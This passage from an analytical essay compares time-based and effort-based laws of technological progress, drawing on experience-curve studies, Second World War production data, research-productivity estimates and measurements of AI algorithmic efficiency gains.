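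According to Lafond and colleagues, an earlier study, Alberth (2008), found experience curves vastly better than a time trend. Alberth forecast a given number of doublings of cumulative production ahead instead of a given number of years, and the size of the disagreement between the studies suggests that details of method matter. The near-tie seems the safer result because it has now appeared in two larger pooled datasets, but these overlap heavily, so the two results are not independent.

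### Technologies with uneven production

Nine of the 51 technologies did have erratic production, with a standard deviation above 0.1 in the yearly growth of cumulative production. The estimates that Lafond and colleagues publish for each technology allow a rough test of the laws on these nine. The table compares how much yearly variation in cost each law leaves unexplained, so a lower number means a better fit.

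| Technology | Variability of growth in cumulative production | Unexplained variation, Moore's law | Unexplained variation, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.133 | 0.383 | 0.380 |
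| Solar modules | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Transistors | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.226 |

Wright's law fits better in five cases and Moore's law in four, and several of the differences are tiny. The clearest success for Wright's law is titanium sponge, the porous metal used to make titanium products. Its production swung widely from year to year, and allowing for those swings removes about a quarter of the unexplained variation in cost. But Moore's law fits better for laser diodes, even though their production grew by far the most unevenly.

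This result doesn't rule out that effort matters. The comparison depends on whether costs fell faster in the years when cumulative production grew faster. If experience takes several years to lower costs, yearly figures would mostly miss the effect. The comparison also uses fits to whole records rather than forecasts, and nine technologies is a very small sample. Still, if the cumulative law were exactly right and experience lowered costs quickly, the law should have shown a clearer advantage here.

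### Solar modules under each law

Solar modules show how much cost forecasts depend on future production. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the log of module cost fell by 0.121 a year and the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. Their Wright exponent is 0.380, so each doubling cut costs by about 23 percent.

If a technology's cost is 100 today, its forecast cost in five years under Moore's law depends only on the date and is 100 × exp(−0.121 × 5), or about 55. Wright's law requires a growth rate for cumulative production. If the old rate continues, Wright's law gives 100 × exp(−0.380 × 0.318 × 5), also about 55. If cumulative production instead doubles twice as fast, every 1.1 years, Moore's law still gives 55, but Wright's law gives 30, a cost that would have taken ten years to reach at the old rate. If growth slows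 so that each doubling takes 4.4 years, Wright's law gives 74.

Even this large difference would be hard to confirm from one industry. Under the approximate error formula that Lafond and colleagues use for long forecasts, the 95 percent range around the Moore's law forecast of 55 runs from roughly 23 to 130. A cost of 30 is well inside that range, so even if the solar industry doubled its rate of expansion for five years and costs fell exactly as Wright's law predicts, the result would not be enough to reject Moore's law. Distinguishing the two laws would take data from many such technologies, or a much bigger change in production.

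Past forecasts for solar have done well. Farmer and Lafond started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and a decline of 10 percent a year, which implies a median price of about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical module cost in 2023 at $0.26 per watt, well within the forecast's error bars. But solar capacity kept growing roughly exponentially over that period, so Wright's law would have given much the same answer.

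*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) tested the Wright's law version on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The researchers made forecasts from successive past dates, using the deployment that actually followed as an input. Most of the later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95 percent ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and volatile record, did worse, but the method had given them wide ranges.

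In the same paper, Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large energy and economic models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6 percent a year, and the highest was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues (2021) compared extrapolations with expert judgement and found that extrapolations from experience curves were more accurate. Even so, the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reports that every method in that comparison, including those based on Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred across six energy technologies. These results support extrapolating trends, but they give little reason to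 prefer one law over the other.

Way and colleagues chose Wright's law anyway, because it fits the intuition that "exerting greater effort induces greater effects". They repeated their analysis with Moore's law and reached similar qualitative conclusions. The intuition is reasonable, but accurate forecasts can't confirm it. In Nordhaus's example, where production has no effect on costs, Wright's law would still forecast well as long as demand kept growing at its old rate. It would fail only when someone expanded production for an unrelated reason.

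Solar power may eventually provide a test between Moore's law and Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment growth has to slow before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and they say it is still an open question which method is best.

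### Patents, performance and the missing software

Support for Moore's law, which ties progress to elapsed time, comes mainly from Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) tracked performance in 28 technological domains and used patents to measure effort. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term change across a succession of different designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory. AI research looks more like a succession of designs, since developers keep replacing their methods.

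In the journal version of the work, Magee and colleagues (2016) reported that time explained more than 70 percent of the variation in log performance in each of the 28 domains. Patents, their measure of effort, explained less than half of it in nine domains. The good fits to time are not very informative, since smoothly growing effort would produce them too. The nine poor fits to patents are harder to reconcile with a law in which effort drives progress, as is the group's finding that performance improved exponentially without exponential growth in patenting.

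Patents may be a poor measure of effort, and how the group counted them may also be a problem. Lafond and colleagues describe the patent measure as annual output. A running total would be smoother and might follow performance better.

In a 2014 doctoral thesis supervised by Magee, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson also favoured time over production as the fundamental variable. Benson found no correlation between the number of patents in a domain and how fast it improved. The best predictor was how often other patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of 0.74. The lack of correlation with patent numbers is weaker evidence for time than it may appear, because under a cumulative law each technology can have its own exponent. A large field working on a difficult technology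 may therefore improve more slowly than a small field working on an easy one.

Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2015), who noted that technologies can improve significantly while hardly any production experience accumulates. This seems more damaging to Wright's law in its original form, because it makes it hard to believe that production always drives improvement. But laboratories can do a great deal of research before a factory opens, so progress could still follow cumulative research effort.

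Software is almost entirely missing from these tests. Neither Farmer and Lafond's list of 66 technologies nor the list of 51 that Lafond and colleagues used includes any. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals, many of them from a 1972 book by a consulting firm. The technologies closest to AI are all hardware, namely transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) explain that estimating a rate of improvement requires performance measurements over long periods, and that in software these "have rarely, if ever, been made".

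The hindcasts also measured effort by production rather than research. Way and colleagues considered models that add research spending or patents but rejected them because the data were limited, the extra parameters encouraged overfitting, and nobody had tested such models properly. So none of these large forecasting tests measured how well research effort, the input that matters for algorithms, predicts progress.

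## Wartime production and research-input studies outside AI

Ordinary learning curves can't show how much experience lowers costs, because falling costs also raise production. The resulting error can be large.

### How a learning curve exaggerates learning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, gave a simple model of the problem. Suppose costs fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and each 1 percent of extra cumulative production lowers them by b percent. Demand grows at a rate d on its own, plus ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Lafond and colleagues, who use the model in their wartime study, show that when everything grows steadily, a plot of cost against cumulative production has the exponent

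(a + bd) / (aε + d)

instead of b. The earlier example of this bias assumed that production had no effect on costs at all. The bias is still large when production has a real effect. Let costs fall by 5 percent a year on their own, let the true exponent b be 0.2, and let demand grow by 10 percent a year plus 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Costs and production then feed each other until costs are falling by 8.75 percent a year and production is growing by 18.75 percent. The measured exponent is the ratio of the two, about 0.47. Each doubling of cumulative production seems to cut costs by 28 percent, when experience really cuts them by 13 percent. A government that paid for an extra doubling on the strength of that curve would be disappointed.

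If a is zero, the formula gives b exactly, however strongly demand responds to price. The exaggeration in this model therefore comes from crediting production with a trend that would have happened anyway. Making demand unresponsive to price would not remove the exaggeration, and in the example it would raise the measured exponent to 0.7. The analyst also has to include a time trend in the regression, which works only if production has not grown smoothly.

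Actual costs also fluctuate randomly, and buyers respond to those fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues describe a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on random shocks that faded slowly. As long as demand responded to price, learning-curve regressions found an effect of experience even though there was none. A convincing test therefore needs buyers who don't much care about cost, and production that falls as well as rises.

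### Orders that followed the war

American arms production in the Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two thirds of the equipment that the two sides produced. Military plans determined most of the orders, which surged, levelled off and then fell. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". In March 1942 the War Production Board had ranked speed of delivery first among its criteria for placing contracts, and it did not list price.

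Cost may still have had some influence on orders. The government could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. Lafond and colleagues reply that factories were working so close to capacity that officials had little choice of supplier. That seems right for the war effort as a whole, but less certain for a particular plant.

Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, one example from the data, began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had fallen sharply by the next spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. This is evidence against the current rate of production as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of time, because cumulative output and elapsed time both kept increasing. Separating them required data on many products with different production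 histories.

They assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or product-plant pairs, mostly aircraft, with some ships and Ford vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

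The second and third datasets also needed an estimate of experience from before the war. For example, American manufacturers had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that every model had a prewar output equal to 20 percent of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, with a wartime output of 680 aircraft, they assumed a prewar output of 136.

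In their main estimates, Lafond and colleagues relate changes in log cost to changes in log cumulative production and a constant that serves as the time trend.

| Dataset | Average fall in cost per month | Exponent on experience | Cost cut per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
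| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

In the published version (2022), Lafond and colleagues conclude that exogenous progress (the time trend) and experience both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". Taken literally, the estimates imply that if experience had grown twice as fast, costs would have fallen 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. They would have fallen no faster if they depended only on time, and twice as fast if they depended only on cumulative experience.

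The existence of an experience effect is better established than its size. Experience and elapsed time were still fairly closely correlated in these data (0.59 to 0.86), though less so than in most earlier work. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch may have its own time trend, but the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate. The effect survives that test in the labour data, but its size depends on whether the regression uses monthly changes in labour hours or their level. Using the level gives an exponent of 0.30 and a time trend of only about 0.4 percent a month, which would attribute less than a tenth of the improvement to time. Lafond and colleagues prefer changes because the errors in the level regression are strongly correlated from month to month. This is a good reason, but "half and half" is clearly a rough summary when the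 split depends so much on this choice.

The results also depend on the researchers' assumptions about earlier experience. Changing those assumptions often raises the share attributed to time, although the researchers think only implausible ones would raise it above about 70 percent.

### What the wartime trend may contain

Research may explain part of the wartime trend. Federal research spending grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly figures for individual products, so their estimates leave it out. If accumulated research lowered costs, they expect this omission to inflate the estimated effects of both time and experience. But they think the bias may be modest, because military research often aimed at better weapons, which can cost more to make.

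In work on renewable energy, according to Lafond and colleagues, Söderholm and Sundqvist found that when they included research spending in their equations, the time trend tended to pick up its effect, while the estimated effect of experience stayed relatively stable. Something similar could have happened in the war data, which didn't include research. The wartime researchers did add total war spending, as a measure of what factories might have learned from each other, and found no consistent effect. The trend therefore doesn't obviously come from spillovers between factories, though it might come from laboratory spillovers.

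The share that the study assigns to time is an upper limit on the share that would have occurred if everyone had stopped working, at least if the regression has measured the effect of experience correctly. For AI, we are interested in research effort of every kind, so the study's time share is a rather different quantity from the one we want.

### The shipyards' new equipment

Investment in buildings and machinery is another possible cause, and the Liberty ships are the best-known example. The wartime data include 2,458 of these American-built cargo ships, from December 1941 to December 1944. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and organisations, and the case became a standard illustration of learning by doing.

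Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, took data on the yards' physical capital and the quality of their ships from wartime records in the National Archives. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the capital data. Lafond and colleagues summarise the result as showing that earlier work had largely overestimated learning, and that labour productivity improved mostly because of the higher capital stock. If a yard adds labour-saving cranes every month while it builds ships, the number of cranes rises with the number of ships built. A regression that includes only the ships then attributes the labour saved by the cranes to experience.

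Thompson also found that some of the measured gain came from lowering quality. A yard can reduce its hours per ship by doing worse work, but that is not technological progress.

Gains from new equipment weaken the case for production experience, but they don't strengthen the case for time, because someone had to decide to buy the equipment and pay for it. The effect of new equipment can also be mistaken for a time trend. Bahk and Gort, whose 1993 work Lafond and colleagues review, studied individual plants and found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for how recent each plant's capital was.

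The same worry applies to the first row of the table. Labour hours exclude the cost of equipment, and the United States expanded its factories enormously during the war. Lafond and colleagues give this as one possible reason why labour requirements fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs. The other two datasets measure costs and prices more broadly, so their smaller effects are probably a safer guide to how much experience lowered costs overall.

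Mishina's study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 bomber, gives less support to cumulative production as an explanation for productivity gains. Mishina controlled for capital and found that productivity stopped improving when the plant scaled production down, even though cumulative output was still rising. Lafond and colleagues report that this doesn't hold across their larger collection of products. Boeing also froze the main B-17 design after building 134 of the eventual 6,981, and later changes were small. AI developers keep changing their designs, so their work is more like Boeing's before the freeze.

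### Progress with nothing to sell

In a large chemical firm, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that the products whose costs most closely followed production experience were those whose manufacturing process the firm had studied in specific research projects. This fits the argument that firms with more production have more reason to do research. In that case, cumulative production would predict costs well even if research caused most of the cost reductions.

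A more direct test is to look for technologies with research but no production. Funk and Magee (2015) found such cases in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*. Funk's essay on the study, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), reports that it covered 13 science-based technologies and that most of the rapid improvement in performance and cost came from new materials that made better use of some physical phenomenon. For example, a chemist who finds a material that carries current more easily can improve a device in the lab before any factory makes it.

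These examples show that production isn't necessary for progress, but either cumulative research or elapsed time could explain the progress that occurred. Choosing between them would require evidence on whether technologies that attracted more research improved faster, or whether a sudden increase in funding sped one up. The examples also come from technologies that improved quickly, so they can't be used to estimate how often research yields nothing.

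### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known attempt to count research across different fields is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The Jones here is Charles Jones, who proposed the idea production function. The paper treats the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

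If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage improvement every year. Bloom and colleagues test whether productivity is constant by dividing the measured growth rate by the number of researchers.

Headcounts are often missing, and they count a good researcher the same as a mediocre one. For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" therefore estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending by the average wage of highly educated workers in the same year, so a researcher who earns twice that average counts as two. If a laboratory's budget quadruples from $10 million to $40 million while the wage doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, its research effort only doubles, from 200 effective researchers to 400.

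For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up research spending by chip makers and their equipment suppliers. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, or roughly 35 percent growth a year, but doubling density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Effective research grew by a little under 7 percent a year, and research productivity fell at the same rate.

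Crop yields show a similar pattern. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by only 1 or 2 percent a year over the long run, and Bloom and colleagues find that the productivity of research on seeds fell by about 5 percent a year. For cancer and heart disease, they measured research by the number of publications and clinical trials, and progress by the years of life saved by lower mortality. Research productivity fell at roughly the same rate as in agriculture.

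The chip figures give a return to research, r in the idea production function, of about 5 (35 divided by 7), so each 1 percent increase in research went with about 5 percent more density. For crops, r is well below 1. The two fields differ too much for either value to be a reliable guide to algorithms. Economists have since applied the same approach to software.

### Would the chips have improved anyway?

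Moore's law probably held because companies hired more researchers as each doubling of chip density became harder. If it depended only on time, the research staff of 1971 could have kept density doubling every two years, and the industry would have spent four decades paying for extra researchers it didn't need, which is much harder to believe. If rising research effort did sustain the pace, the straight line of Moore's law isn't evidence that progress depends on time alone.

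A weakness of this argument is that research on chips grew fairly smoothly, so the figures alone can't separate its effect from that of elapsed time. The case against the time-indexed law rests on how odd the companies' behaviour would be if the law were true.

Competition could also explain their behaviour. A chip maker that spends more may reach the next generation before its rivals, so every firm may have to match its spending, even if their combined spending barely changes when that generation arrives. Such races probably wasted some effort, but for the time-indexed law to hold exactly, they would have had to waste all of the increase. Similar waste would also have had to occur in seed breeding and medical research, where the competition is quite different. On this evidence, the parallelisation exponent λ could easily be well below 1 but is unlikely to be zero.

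Chip makers also planned around Moore's law, so they may have raised spending to whatever the next doubling required. The target for progress would then have determined the effort, which is another case of reverse causation. This would explain why effort grew at just the rate that kept progress steady, which otherwise looks like a coincidence.

### Objections to the count

Dividing spending by wages treats research as though labor were its only input. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes that studies of innovation have paid less attention to capital than to human inputs. Chip research needs a lot of expensive equipment. If the price of that equipment rose faster than wages, the wage-based measure overstates the growth of effort. If the price fell relative to wages, as the price of computing did, the measure understates that growth. But to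 account for the whole eighteenfold increase, the cost of a typical unit of research would have to have risen eighteenfold relative to skilled wages. Dividing by general consumer prices instead would make effort seem to have grown even more, because skilled wages rose faster than consumer prices.

Deciding which research to count is also hard. A chip company's budget pays for work on power consumption and new kinds of product as well as density, and if those took a growing share, the effort devoted to density rose less than eighteenfold. Leaving out relevant university research could bias the figure in either direction, depending on how fast that research grew. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower and broader counts of company research, and productivity still fell.

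Their focus on individual fields answers a related objection to economy-wide figures. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. That could happen without ideas getting harder to find, if the number of different products grew and each had a constant number of researchers. Looking at chips or corn separately largely removes this possibility. Nintil, a science and technology blog, points to a follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, who used the same method outside the United States and also found ideas getting harder to find. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers the original paper alongside other evidence and agrees, with the qualification in the title.

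Some of the dispute is about what "harder" means. A chip researcher today adds far more transistors in absolute terms than one did in 1971, and research productivity falls only if we measure progress in percentages. The choice of units matters for the claim in the paper's title, but much less for whether progress follows time or effort, because it doesn't affect whether more research would have brought the next chip sooner.

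The simple ratio also assumes that λ is 1, meaning that no research effort is lost to duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, an eighteenfold increase in researchers amounts to only about a fourfold increase in useful effort, and ideas have become harder to find at a much slower rate. The return r is about 5 in both cases, so the chip figures can't show how much a sudden jump in research would have sped up progress.

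## Trends in measured AI efficiency over time

Researchers can measure the efficiency of AI fairly directly, because developers publish their models' test scores and often disclose enough detail to estimate how much computation the training took. Anson Ho of Epoch AI says an estimate needs each model's training computation, some measure of its capability, and its release date. He does not list the amount of research behind the model. Release dates are public, but laboratories rarely disclose how many people or chips they devoted to a method. Nearly every study of algorithmic progress therefore plots efficiency against time, without testing whether time is the right variable.

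The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and measure how quickly that computation falls. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The alternative is a statistical model that relates performance to computation and date across many AI models. Under both methods, algorithmic progress is the improvement that growth in training computation doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Measured progress therefore also includes anything else that raises scores, such as better training data and practice for the test.

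### Image recognition after AlexNet

*AI and Efficiency* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an influential early study from OpenAI, measured how much less computation it took to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. The target was 79.1 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Training AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or 3.1 days at a trillion operations per second. By May 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed only 0.069 teraflop/s-days, 44 times less. Over those seven years, the requirement halved about every 15 or 16 months.

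The trend is based on only six networks, and efficiency improved unevenly. It rose by a factor of about 2.5 in the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, then nearly doubled in the next three months. With so few data points, it is hard to tell whether efficiency grew exponentially at a steady rate or in a series of steps.

Other tasks improved faster. A translation system matched an older one with 61 times less computation after three years, and OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less after three months. Hernandez and Brown left open whether AI has an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law, but they thought similar rates were more likely on tasks with comparable investment in researchers or computing. The trend therefore describes well-funded fields, and a field that lost its funding might not follow it.

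Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu objected in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the result depends heavily on the chosen accuracy. In their data, the computation needed for 60 percent accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, a threefold gain per year. For 88 percent accuracy, close to the best any network had achieved, it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold per year, which is too large to take literally.

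Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one statistical model to networks at many levels of accuracy, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months for that figure. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45 percent of Erdil and Besiroglu's measured progress in image classification to more computation, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. They calculated these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

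### Where time enters the scaling law

*Algorithmic progress in language models* extended this approach to text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by how well each model predicted unseen text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a long-established test collection. They started from a *scaling law*, an equation for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow:

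L = E + c₁/N^p + c₂/D^q

L is the loss, a measure of error. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants. To allow for better algorithms, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date:

N_eff = N · exp(uY) and D_eff = D · exp(vY)

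Here Y is the number of years since a reference date. If u is 0.4, a model with a billion parameters built one year after that date performs as well as one with about 1.5 billion built at that date. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at a rate of u + v per year even if actual compute stays fixed. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(u + v) years.

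Their estimate was about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Ho's later essay for Epoch AI uses updated data and gives a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

In this equation, algorithms improve only as the date advances. The team compared about 90 versions, some with different scaling for different kinds of network, but the equation has no term for researchers or experiments. By Sahal's equivalence, replacing Y with the logarithm of cumulative research effort would give about as good a fit if effort grew exponentially. The eight-month figure therefore estimates how fast efficiency grew, assuming a constant rate over time. Versions without that assumption, in which the exponents p and q changed over time, predicted held-out data almost as well.

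The equation also implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and could distort the estimate. A laboratory can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train and on how much data. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes gains from the algorithms to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a laboratory use less data, the regression overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

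Some evidence suggests that the study overestimated efficiency growth. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, q, at about 0.37, while the regression gave about 0.04. If this gap is taken at face value, the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and efficiency would have risen by about 12 percent a year instead of nearly tripling. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

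A rate as low as 12 percent a year seems hard to reconcile with what small developers can now do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes a factor of about six in this drop to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything else, or nearly a doubling every year. This breakdown is a guess, and part of the factor of 100 comes from keeping the chips busier, which is not algorithmic efficiency as defined here. Still, 12 percent a year would give a factor of only 2.2 over seven years.

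### Estimates from many benchmarks

Predicting text is only one skill, and tests of other skills quickly become too easy to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI uses the method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score.

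They then modelled capability as

C = k · log F + b

where F is training computation, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that share a recipe but differ in size. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models qualified, with four models in each, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

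The main weakness of this estimate is its sensitivity to k, which the formula divides by inside an exponential. With the same yearly rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give a 4.4-fold gain and 0.12 would give a 12-fold gain. Both values are within the range of the three Llama generations. With statistical error included, the results range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and estimated a gain of about 9-fold.

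These figures still mostly cover *pretraining*, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now also put a lot of effort into *post-training*, which includes teaching the pretrained model to reason through a problem before answering, but few publish how much computation this takes. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that efficiency across the whole training process improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

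Ho is also suspicious of the guess that efficiency grows 10-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly million-fold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Some of this difference might come from better data, and from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. They related training computation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering a broad range of subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their analysis included separate terms for three release periods and for each major developer. Efficiency gains shared by all developers totaled a factor of 7.5 between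 the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

The differences between developers were much larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its training computation, and Microsoft got about 61 times as much. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release period.

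These gaps between companies rule out the simplest time-indexed law, in which a developer's efficiency depends only on the date. A time-indexed law might still describe the field as a whole, with individual companies scattered around the trend. Mertens and colleagues had no measure of each company's research effort, so they couldn't test whether effort explains the scatter. Microsoft's lead probably comes more from its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by other AI models, than from doing 26 times as much research as DeepSeek.

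For the best models, computation mattered far more than efficiency gains. The best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much training computation as the best model of the first, and computation accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of leading models. Efficiency gains were mainly in small models. The smallest training run that could reach a modest score of 15 percent, adjusted for guessing, shrank 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

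### Catching up is easier than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that often go by the same name. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better algorithms would improve the best models for a given amount of training computation. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can use distillation and already know that the goal is achievable.

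Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then drew a trend line through the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 at each of several capability levels. The median line implies that efficiency rose 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most implies nearly 60-fold a year.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which shows how fragile the method is. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. By Scher's figures, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less computation. The line is so steep because Grok 3, which happened to come first, used a lot of computation for its capability, not because anyone discovered a vastly better algorithm that week.

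Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the ECI paper, argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the results. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted this but still considered the method unreliable because the lines varied so much. They disagreed much less in their forecasts of how cheaply someone could match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. Scher expected a 20-fold saving and Shah about 13-fold.

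### Why the range is so wide

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that AI efficiency improves 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that needs 100 units of computation today would need about 11 in two years at the lowest rate and about 0.03 at the highest.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI | Matching AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
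| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition at many accuracy levels | 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, by text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, many benchmarks | 6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms, many benchmarks | 9× |
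| Ho's essay, Epoch AI | All training, including post-training (best guess) | 10× |
| Scher | Catch-up, median of capability levels | 16× |
| Scher | Catch-up, weighted average | Nearly 60× |

Much of the spread comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress affects how soon small developers will be able to train a dangerous model. The effect of automating AI research depends on frontier progress, so the 60-fold figure is the wrong one for estimating that effect. Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it requires knowing how well a developer would have done by spending far more computation on old methods, and developers rarely run that experiment.

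Including post-training also raises the estimates. In an essay, Ho estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests. A single advance of that size can account for most of a two-year trend, even if such advances don't happen every two years. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, so they partly shift computation from training to use.

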